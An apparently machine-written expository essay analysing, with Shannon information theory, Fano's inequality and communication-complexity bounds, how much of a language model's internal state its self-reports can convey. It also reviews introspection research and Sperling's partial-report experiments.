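# Information-theoretic limits on how much of a language model's internal state its words can report

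## Internal states, self-reports and how information is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text, computes with long lists of numbers, and writes a continuation piece by piece. People often ask these models to explain their answers, and the models readily produce explanations. Suppose a user asks a model to add 48 and 37, gets 85, and then asks how it arrived at 85. The model might say in three sentences that it added 8 and 7 to get 15, carried the 1, and added up the tens. The computation behind the answer involved millions of numbers, and there may be none that corresponds to a carried 1. Textbook addition is common in the training data, so a model could recite the method without having used it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they calculate.

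The three sentences are a self-report, meaning text in which a model describes its own internal state, reasoning or dispositions. They are tiny compared with the computation they describe. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing can reveal about another, can help determine whether that difference in size limits how complete or honest a self-report can be. Answering that question also takes some knowledge of what the numbers in the computation are and how any of them affect the words.

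### From text to numbers and back

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At first it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer of the model then reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers, and in large models the vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers. A model with 96 layers and a vector of ten thousand numbers computes about a million residual stream values for each token. The internal state is all of these values plus everything else the model computes, at every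 layer and token position.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Attention uses three further vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that the query encodes what information a token needs, the key encodes what information it can provide, and the value encodes the content it contributes. An attention head compares the current query with the keys at this position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The model stores the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer to avoid recomputing them.

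After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. That token becomes the input at the next position, and the process repeats.

This arrangement matters for self-reports because the computation that produced 85 is over by the time the model writes "I carried the 1". Its only remaining traces are the visible text, which anybody can read, and the stored keys and values, which attention heads can still read. Each head reads only what earlier positions held just below its own layer, so a result that layer 60 wrote at an earlier position cannot be read until layer 61. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the general proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate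 across layers and positions.

A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They also found hints that some neurons and attention heads erase earlier content to make room. The upper layers therefore work from a compressed version of what the lower layers computed, even before the model puts any of it into words.

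### What a self-report can be about

"I am thinking about bread" describes a momentary state. "I carried the 1" describes the computation that led to an answer. That computation involves many states and the causal relations between them, so a snapshot of a single layer would not show whether the report is true. "I tend to take risks" describes a disposition of the model as a whole, which is present in every conversation because it is encoded in the weights, the numbers fixed in training.

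Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others. Lindsey discusses an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky decisions and found that the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked. This describes a disposition accurately, but it need not involve looking at any passing state, since training might have shifted one representation that affects both the choices and the self-description. Lindsey would call this self-modeling and reserve "introspection" for access to states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as reasoning about the model's own policy, meaning its way of responding to situations, and reports that leading models have privileged access to theirs. Performance did not carry over in any simple way from one task or model to another.

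### What counts as introspection

Here, a self-report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the state it describes caused it by a path that does not pass through the model's visible text. This definition is a shorter, less strict version of Lindsey's, which has four criteria.

Accuracy is the simplest criterion, and a model that claims knowledge it lacks fails it. Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but it learned the sentence in training and can produce it without inspecting its internal state. Internality requires that the causal path stay inside the network. A model that concludes from its bizarre recent replies that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its safety training) fails this criterion, because an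 outsider could draw the same conclusion from the transcript.

Lindsey's remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, requires an internal representation of having a thought, separate from the thought itself. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model toward the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true and grounded, and the route was internal, but it fails this criterion because the model registered nothing about its own state before that last word.

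Lindsey's experiments test for this criterion only indirectly, as Lindsey acknowledges, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* why it is so hard to establish. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows too long could detect tampering reliably without any self-monitoring in an interesting sense. They compare what the rule lacks to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. This objection is serious if the question is whether models have something like human self-awareness, but it matters much less if the question is about information. If the rule and a self-monitoring system print the same words on the same occasions, a reader learns exactly as much about the activations from either one, so the trimmed definition leaves the criterion out.

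The definition has to keep internality, because without it the definition is close to the "lightweight" one that Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. Their definition requires a description of an internal state or mechanism to be accurate and causally linked to that state or mechanism. Their test case was a model that wrote a sentence and then estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random token choice is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that a third party could make the same estimate by the same method. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model's estimates followed the style of the text instead of the actual temperature. That paper uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, since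 you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your expression or what you tell them.

A model can seem to report its internal states when it is only reading its input. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's own activations and showed the model some labeled examples. The model then labeled new sentences well. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with an arbitrary direction in the activations that, unlike the original, did not line up with the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label. In another version of the task, simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the model or better. Although the original labels came from the activations, they could be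 inferred from the sentences.

In a more favorable result, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' verbal judgments of grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews both findings and describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

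### Measuring information in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the number of possibilities that a message rules out. A state S with eight equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. The general formula is H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible values. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely. If one value occurs half the time and the other seven share the rest evenly, entropy drops to about 2.4 bits because the value is easier to guess.

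Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. Suppose S has eight equally likely values, and R is a report that names only the correct half, "one of the first four" or "one of the last four". The report reduces the reader's uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so it carries 1 bit about S. If it names the wrong half one time in ten, at random, it carries only about 0.53 bits. If it always names the wrong half, it carries the full bit again, because a reader who knows the pattern can reverse it. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure whether a report is true. Shannon wrote that the meaning of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

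Channel capacity is the most information that a channel can carry per use, however the sender encodes the message. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which can carry 5 bits. A yes-or-no answer has a capacity of 1 bit, so singling out one of eight states takes at least three answers. The actual rate can be below capacity, depending on what the sender transmits. A token of ordinary prose carries a few bits.

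Entropy is measured over a range of possibilities, and the relevant range depends on the subject of the report. For a report about a momentary state, the range is the set of states that different prompts could produce. The weights stay the same across prompts, so for a report about the model as a whole, the range is the set of models the reader might be dealing with. The uncertainty also depends on what the reader already has. Most users have only the text, but someone with the weights, the full text and enough computing power could rerun the model and recover every activation, leaving no uncertainty about the state.

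### The chain from state to reader

The written report R draws on the internal state S through Z, the part of the state that the model can put into words. Z may be small. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, presents evidence that models can report, manipulate and reason with a small set of their representations, but cannot report a much larger volume of processing. The full chain runs from S to Z to R to the reader.

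A theorem called the data processing inequality governs chains of this kind. If S affects R only by way of Z, then R cannot carry more information about S than Z does:

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;Z)

The proof starts with a reader who has both Z and R. This reader learns nothing more about S from R, because once Z is fixed, anything else that shaped R, such as random sampling or habits of phrasing from training, has no further connection with S. Z and R together therefore provide exactly as much information about S as Z alone. Taking Z away cannot, on average, leave the reader better informed, so R alone provides at most as much information about S as Z does.

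In the eight-state example, suppose Z preserves only which of four pairs the state belongs to, which is 2 bits. The report R then cannot carry more than 2 bits about S, even if it is ten pages long and vividly detailed. Any detail beyond those 2 bits is confabulation, which is fluent, plausible text with no basis in the state it supposedly describes. By the same reasoning, R cannot carry more information about S than the capacity of the text, which is the most its words can carry about anything. The lower of these two limits applies.

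Other researchers have used the inequality similarly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to each step from the correct answer through the prompt and the internal representation to the output. This separates information the prompt never contained from information the model lost in encoding or decoding it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) compare the information about a correct value available in the hidden state with the information the output uses. They call the ratio of used to available information routing efficiency, and it cannot exceed one.

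The theorem is sound, but it applies only if S affects R solely through Z. This is true by definition if Z means everything in the state that can influence the words. If Z means only the representations that a particular instrument detects, S may also affect R in ways that bypass Z. The prompt is another complication because it shapes both the state and the report. A model that has just read a question about tomatoes can guess that its activations have something to do with tomatoes, and the guess will carry information about S without any introspection. Concept injection, Lindsey's technique of adding a vector for a known concept to the activations, helps with this problem because it changes the state while the prompt stays the same.

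The same inequality applies to the last link, from report to reader. A reader may lose information by misunderstanding the report. Combining the report with other evidence, such as the prompt or direct measurements of the activations, may also tell the reader more than the report alone could convey.

A report is more complete the more of S the reader can recover from R. It is honest if it doesn't state, or lead the reader to believe, anything the model represents as false.

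## Counting the bits: how much a state holds and how much a token carries

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. Computers commonly store an activation as a 16-bit number, so a token can encode roughly one activation, while the residual stream at a single token position contains thousands.

This comparison is the bandwidth argument, which comes up most often in debates over whether models should reason in vectors instead of words. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, compare about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 1 to 2,700. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors) quotes a similar estimate from the forecast *AI 2027*. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that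 a standard model can send its most processed results back to its lowest layers only by writing a token. Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, raises the same concern about models trained to explain themselves, describing natural language as "coarse, low-bandwidth".

A self-report of a given length can distinguish only so many internal states. If there are vastly more possible states than possible reports, many different states must share a report, and the reader can't tell which of them the model was in. This limit applies even to a careful, honest model, so training a model to be more honest would not raise it.

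The bound takes one line to derive. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of bits the report R reveals about the state S equals the number of bits S reveals about R:

I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S) ≤ H(R) ≤ n log₂|V|

H(R|S) is the uncertainty about the report that remains once the state is known, and it comes from random sampling. It cannot be negative, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because a vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|ⁿ different reports of n tokens, and entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

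For example, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) ran OLMo 3 32B, a model with public weights, at 16 bits per number. Its residual stream has 5,120 numbers at each of 64 layers, so each token position holds 64 × 5,120 × 16, or about 5.2 million bits. A 200-token report drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most about 3,320 bits, roughly 1/1,600 of that. Writing out the numbers for one position would take more than 300,000 tokens, the length of a very long novel, and a 1,000-token prompt would take a thousand times as many. These figures leave out the feed-forward neurons and the queries, keys and values.

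### Fluent text carries far less than the maximum

A report would carry 16.6 bits per token only if every token were equally likely at every step, which would make the text gibberish. In real sentences, spelling, grammar and subject matter make most possible next tokens very unlikely. Shannon estimated that printed English carries about 1 bit per character, compared with about 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely.

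Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) made a comparable estimate per token in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. They ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 Reddit stories and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token. The average surprise was 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate a 200-token report carries about 740 bits, less than a quarter of the maximum. Even this is an upper bound for such text, because an imperfect predictor has a higher average surprise than a perfect one would.

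If self-reports behave like other prose, the second page of one adds less information than the first. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits needed to encode each further character kept falling as the preceding context grew to about 10,000 characters, and that a growing share of tokens became almost certain.

Text written by models seems to carry no more information per character than text written by people. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long-form prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose, after reducing both to letters and spaces. Scheibner and colleagues give an average of 4.8 characters per token for an earlier OLMo model on web text. At that average, 0.74 bits per character is about 3.5 bits per token. Self-reports probably carry fewer bits per token,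 since they cover a narrower subject than general prose and reuse stock sentences.

Some published entropies are much lower, but they measure something else. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. They found that alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 (about 3.6 bits) to 1.2 (about 0.26 bits). Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems, and about half were below 0.01.

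Both studies measured the entropy that remains given the prompt, and the prompt already fixes the state from which the answer starts. Their figures therefore measure the sampler's randomness, which corresponds to H(R|S), the term that the formula subtracts. Multiplying 0.26 bits by 200 tokens therefore doesn't give a 52-bit limit on what an assistant's report can carry about its state. If a model always writes the same report in the same state, H(R|S) is zero, but its reports can still be very informative as long as they change when the state changes.

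### How much one vector holds in practice

The figure of 5.2 million bits also needs correcting, because it is a nominal count of the storage that the numbers occupy. It counts two vectors as different even if they differ only in the last bit of one number, although the model would do practically the same thing with either. Multiplying by 64 layers inflates the count further. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of what layer 30 holds is still there at layer 31 and is counted again.

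Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a language model could extract from one vector. They froze the model, put a single adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned the vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. They defined information gain as the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total cross-entropy on the passage. Llama-3.2-1B has input vectors of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, or 32,768 nominal bits, and the gain averaged about 2,120 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 4,870 bits out of 65,536. In both models, the gain was roughly 7% of the nominal figure.

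The longest passage that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce from a single vector was 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose. When Kuratov and colleagues used random words instead, the limit dropped to 792 tokens, but the information gain hardly changed, at about 4,540 bits. Random words are harder to predict, so each one uses more of the vector's capacity, which is limited by the number of bits rather than the number of tokens.

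Kuratov and colleagues counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens when shown the correct text up to each point. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, so a model writing on its own went wrong almost immediately. They instead lengthened the passage one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step. The passages that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced under this stricter test still averaged about 1,440 tokens and 4,400 bits.

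However, the vectors were useless as summaries. Models did worse on multiple-choice questions with a vector in front of the input, even when they also had the original passage. With the vector, they failed almost completely when they had to write out answers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model through a recitation without giving it content it can use flexibly.

These experiments show how much an optimizer can force into an input vector, which may be far more than a vector holds while a model answers an ordinary question. Even so, 4,870 bits is more than six times what a 200-token report carries at 3.7 bits per token. Measuring effective capacity reduces the gap for this one vector from about ninety-fold to under seven-fold. The remaining gap is due to the report's length, since the model could put the vector's contents into words but needed about 1,500 tokens.

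### The text already determines the state

A more basic objection is that most of these bits were never uncertain. Unless somebody intervenes in the computation, a reader who can rerun the model on the same text has no uncertainty about the state:

H(S | text, weights) = 0

For a fixed model, the entropy of the state over a range of prompts cannot exceed the entropy of the prompts. A 100-token prompt in ordinary prose carries about 370 bits. The residual stream over those 100 positions takes more than 500 million bits to store, but a reader who knows the weights has at most about 370 bits of uncertainty about its contents.

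A 200-token report has room for the whole prompt, so the model could repeat it. A reader with the weights could then recover every activation, which makes the repeated prompt a complete report of the internal state by Shannon's measure. But it wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked what the model was thinking, and it involves no introspection, because the reader could have copied the prompt without asking. A complete description can therefore be short and still leave the reader to compute and interpret the activations, a problem the bandwidth argument misses by treating the size of the state as the obstacle.

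The objection has limits in practice. The state also depends on facts about the model that aren't in the text, and users who have only the text lack those facts. Exact recomputation requires the same software, too. Rubin and colleagues report that some of their reruns failed to reproduce saved activations within the tolerance they set, and that results depended on how the software implemented attention.

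A transcript no longer determines a model's internal state when someone changes the activations directly. In the main experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activations at one of them, leaving the text unchanged. The choice of sentence alone adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, that no reader could find in the words. A single digit is enough to report that choice, so the limited capacity of words can't explain any errors in the model's answer.

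### Whether the state preserves the text

Even if the text determines the state, the state might not preserve all of the text. Attention averages values together and normalization rescales vectors, so two different prompts could in principle produce the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, a standard transformer is injective, meaning that it gives every possible prompt, up to its maximum length, a different vector at the last token position. Their theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method.

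Nikolaou and colleagues start with the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors, treated as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of being in it. The researchers construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent from randomly chosen starting weights also has no chance of ending in the thin set. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

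Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same final vector in any of the models they tested. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the theorem to recover prompts from activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough to determine the prompt, but they leave open how to recover the text from it efficiently.

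The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but real machines round. A vector of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^81,920 values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 5,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a vector, although nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no such collisions in samples of prompts, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

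Within those limits, once the weights are fixed, the text and the state identify each other, so they have the same entropy. The network rearranges the information in the prompt without adding any. However, two prompts count as distinct even if their vectors differ by too little to affect anything the model does. Injectivity therefore shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model can use or report it.

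### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who would learn nothing from being told the result of a calculation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code. But an interceptor with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from them.

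Let F be the set of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use. H_F(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in F achieves after seeing X, and H_F(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X)

If F contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller F, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message cannot increase its mutual information with the plans, but it greatly increases the usable information. Usable information also depends on direction, since it may be easy to predict Y from X and practically impossible to predict X from Y.

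The same distinction applies inside a network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation can have high mutual information with a variable but encode it so nonlinearly that a simple reader extracts little. It also describes a conditional version of usable information, which is the information one source makes usable beyond what another already provides. This measure suits self-reports because the reader normally has the conversation and wants to know what the report adds.

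Suppose a user wants to know whether a model treated a request as a test. The text and the weights determine the answer, so a report adds nothing for a reader who has both and unlimited computing power. The user can't do the computation and thinks the two answers are equally likely, so they have 1 bit of uncertainty. As in the eight-state example, a report that is wrong one time in ten provides about 0.53 bits, which are usable information for this user. Someone who had downloaded the weights but didn't know how to interpret the activations would gain just as much.

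Usable information can even exceed the capacity of the report. For example, if a reader holds an encrypted file containing a million bits of unpredictable data, a message with the 128-bit key makes all million bits readable. Self-reports could work similarly. If a model added two very long numbers by carrying digits and truthfully says so, the reader can work out every carry from the numbers in the prompt, though the report mentioned none of them. The bound n log₂|V| limits what the words convey by themselves, but not what they help a reader work out from other evidence.

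All of this depends on the report being true. A false account of the addition yields a complete and plausible set of carries that never took place, whereas a wrong key produces obvious nonsense. A reader who needed the report to work out the state often can't check whether the report is true.

### Whether tokens keep the distinctions that matter

One can also accept the arithmetic but deny that the missing bits are a loss. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the reply that tokens divide the space of vectors "into bins that we care about", so whatever they discard is superfluous. Similarly, a doctor's note that reads "fracture, left wrist" omits nearly everything in the X-ray file but keeps what the treatment depends on. The article adds that discrete units may be more reliable than continuous ones and make errors easier to correct. It also cites a counterargument from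 the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors were tokens representing the sounds of human speech.

Some evidence suggests that tokens leave out something useful. In the full-bandwidth transformer, Wang and colleagues feed the final layer's vector back into the model along with the token it has just produced. Models of this kind with a billion parameters matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. But a standard model also keeps the computation that its tokens leave out, in stored keys and values that higher layers can read, so part of the gain may come from giving lower layers access to results they could not otherwise reach. The information that helps a model continue a text also may not be what a person would want it to report.

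Words are probably less efficient for self-reports than for ordinary writing. People developed them for things they can observe and discuss, such as bread, wrists and sums, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model's internal states to fit the same categories. A model may treat two situations differently because of a distinction that no word marks, and describing that distinction might take a paragraph of approximations. A yes or no is enough to answer a question English already has words for, such as whether the model relied on a hint in the prompt.

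## How many bits an honest answer needs, and how many a complete one needs

A user who asks a model whether it relied on a hint in the prompt wants one bit of information. Lying saves no space, because a false "no" is as long as a true one. The model can also answer that it can't tell, which raises the maximum from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A single token can hold ten times as much.

A complete answer needs far more bits than an honest one. If a report is too short to be complete, the reader has to guess the rest, and information theory gives a lower bound on how often those guesses will be wrong.

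### The least error a short report allows

Suppose a question has M equally likely answers. The reader studies the report and picks one, and P is the probability that this guess is wrong. Fano's inequality relates P to the uncertainty that remains:

H(answer | guess) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1)

H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the formula by splitting the remaining uncertainty into two parts. Whether the guess is right accounts for H₂(P) bits. The guess is wrong with probability P, and choosing among the other M − 1 candidates then takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits.

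In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a model has to say which of nine sentences the researchers tampered with, which takes about 3.17 bits. If the report carries only 1 bit about the sentence, 2.17 bits of uncertainty remain, and the inequality requires the error rate P to be at least 0.40, however the report is read. This error rate is achievable, because a report that names the right sentence 60% of the time, and otherwise one of the other eight at random, carries almost exactly 1 bit.

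A single digit could hold the full answer, but some of the needed information could already be missing from Z, the part of the state that the model can put into words. If only 1 bit about the sentence reaches Z, the error rate is at least 40% however long the report is, and training can't lower that minimum without changing Z. For a yes-or-no question, 0.1 bits in Z would mean an error rate of at least 32%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

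When M is large, a simpler version is accurate enough. Scarlett and Cevher show that keeping the error rate at or below δ takes at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1 bits. For a question with a million possible answers and a 5% error rate, that is about 18 bits, or five tokens of ordinary prose, so even very fine-grained questions can be answered briefly one at a time.

The simplified bound can greatly understate the error rate when the report has a fixed length. For the same million answers and a 10-bit report, it gives a minimum error rate of 45%. But ten bits allow only 1,024 reports, which can identify at most 1,024 of the million answers, so the reader is wrong at least 99.9% of the time. The bound is lower because it also covers reports of varying length. A report that gave the exact answer half the time and was blank otherwise would carry 10 bits on average and leave the reader wrong about 50%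 of the time.

If a model has only weak evidence about which sentence the researchers changed, "probably the fourth" is an honest reply even if it is mistaken. The reply would be dishonest if the model claimed more certainty than it internally represents itself as having.

### Question first or report first

The number of bits a reader needs depends heavily on whether the model knows the question before it writes. Suppose a state is described by 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. A reader who wants to know one of them needs about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) to specify which fact, and the answer takes 1 bit. The answer carries less information when one outcome is much more likely than the other. For a fact that is true 1% of the time, the answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

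Suppose the model writes its report before the reader chooses a question. Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes a version in which Alice holds a string of n bits and Bob holds the number of one position in it. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he has to work out the bit at his position. As *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) points out, Alice doesn't know which bit Bob will need, so she can't send only that one.

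If Bob must always be right, Alice has to send n bits. If her messages were shorter, two different strings would share the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them whenever he asked about a position where they differ.

Tolerating errors lowers the cost, though not by much if Bob needs high accuracy. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, proved that if Bob can recover any bit he chooses with probability at least p, the message must contain at least

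(1 − H₂(p)) n

bits. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives the intuition. Bob starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each position. After reading the message he can predict that bit with probability p, which leaves him with at most H₂(p) bits of uncertainty, so the message has supplied at least 1 − H₂(p). The positions are independent, so these amounts add up, and their sum can't exceed the length of the message.

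With 1,000 facts and 95% accuracy, H₂(p) is about 0.286 and the minimum is about 714 bits. The number of tokens needed depends on how many bits each token carries. The table uses the maximum of 16.6 bits per token, the 3.7 bits that Zhong and colleagues measured for stories, and 1 bit, which might suit very formulaic text.

| Accuracy on any later question | Minimum bits for 1,000 facts | Tokens at 16.6 bits | Tokens at 3.7 bits | Tokens at 1 bit |
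|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 82 | 5 | 22 | 82 |
| 75% | 189 | 11 | 51 | 189 |
| 90% | 531 | 32 | 144 | 531 |
| 95% | 714 | 43 | 193 | 714 |
| 99% | 919 | 55 | 248 | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 270 | 1,000 |

*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) derives the case in the first row by applying Fano's inequality to each bit separately, with an error rate of one third.

Ambainis and colleagues constructed a code that comes close to these minimums, with an extra length that grows only with the logarithm of n. For 95% accuracy, it uses a list of strings chosen so that every possible string differs from at least one of them in at most about 5% of positions. Alice sends the number of the listed string nearest to hers, and a random reshuffling keeps the errors from always falling on the same positions. A more obvious method is to state 900 of 1,000 facts exactly and let Bob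 guess the rest. This also gives 95% accuracy on average, but it takes 900 bits and is useless to anyone who asks about the other 100 facts.

A 200-token report in ordinary prose has just enough capacity for about 1,000 independent facts at 95% accuracy, although real prose is far from an optimal code and would do worse. A million facts would need at least 714,000 bits, or about 193,000 tokens of prose. If the reader first asks about one particular fact, the question grows only to 20 bits, and the answer still takes 1 bit.

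Facts about a real internal state are unlikely to be independent, so a complete report needs fewer bits. If 1,000 facts together contain H bits, the same proof gives a minimum of H − 1,000 × H₂(p) bits. For H = 500 and 95% accuracy, the minimum is 214 bits. A reader who can infer some of the facts from the conversation needs even fewer.

A suspicious reader might keep the question secret so that the model can't tailor its answer to it, but secrecy removes the saving in bits. *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* observes that the minimum of (1 − H₂(p))n also applies when someone wants to learn one entry in another party's database without revealing anything about which entry it is. The reader can partly hide the question by mixing it with 19 decoys. The answers then take 20 bits, but the questions reveal that the fact the reader cares about is one of those twenty.

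### Sperling's experiments with letters

People also do better when they learn the question before they report. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed five people cards of letters and numbers for 50 milliseconds. They insisted that they had seen more than they could write down. On cards with three rows of four symbols, they reported an average of 4.3 symbols correctly. On other cards, varying the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds made almost no difference.

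Sperling then asked for only one row, indicated by a high, middle or low tone that sounded just after the card had disappeared. Participants now got about three of the row's four symbols right. Since they couldn't know in advance which row they would have to report, Sperling multiplied by three and concluded that an average of 9.1 of the twelve symbols had been available, or 40.6 of a possible 53.6 bits. The whole reports come to only about 19 bits at the same rate per symbol. When the tone came a second late, accuracy fell to 38%, or between four and five of the twelve symbols, about as many as in the whole reports.

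Sperling compared the method to a school exam, where a few questions are enough to estimate how much a student knows, provided the student doesn't learn the questions too far in advance. The experiment shows how much more a cue can reveal. But whole reports were limited because most of the image was gone before participants could write it down, not because of the capacity of language. Their answer grid had a square for every symbol.

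Researchers still disagree about what the participants experienced. Block (2011), in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, argues that they consciously saw all or almost all of the letters, and that conscious perception therefore holds more than a person can report or think about at once. Critics reply that the participants were conscious only of vague letter-like shapes or scattered fragments, and that the details stayed unconscious until the tone drew attention to them. Kouider and colleagues supported the fragment view by adding flipped letters to the display. Participants sometimes mistook these for real letters in rows that the tone had not picked out. Block objects that this display was faint and followed by a masking pattern, so participants recalled only about 1.5 symbols per row. Even then, he notes, such mistakes were uncommon, at 10% to 15%. He also sees no independent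 evidence for an unconscious memory as detailed as the critics' explanation requires.

Phillips (2011), in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, challenges the multiplication by three, which assumes that participants would have experienced the top row the same way if the tone had cued the bottom one. But later events can change how people perceive earlier ones. For example, a pattern shown shortly after an image can make the image invisible, and a sound can change whether two moving dots seem to bounce off each other. The tone may have helped determine which letters participants experienced, in which case multiplying by three overstates what they experienced on any one trial. Phillips doesn't dispute that the brain briefly stored information about nearly all the letters.

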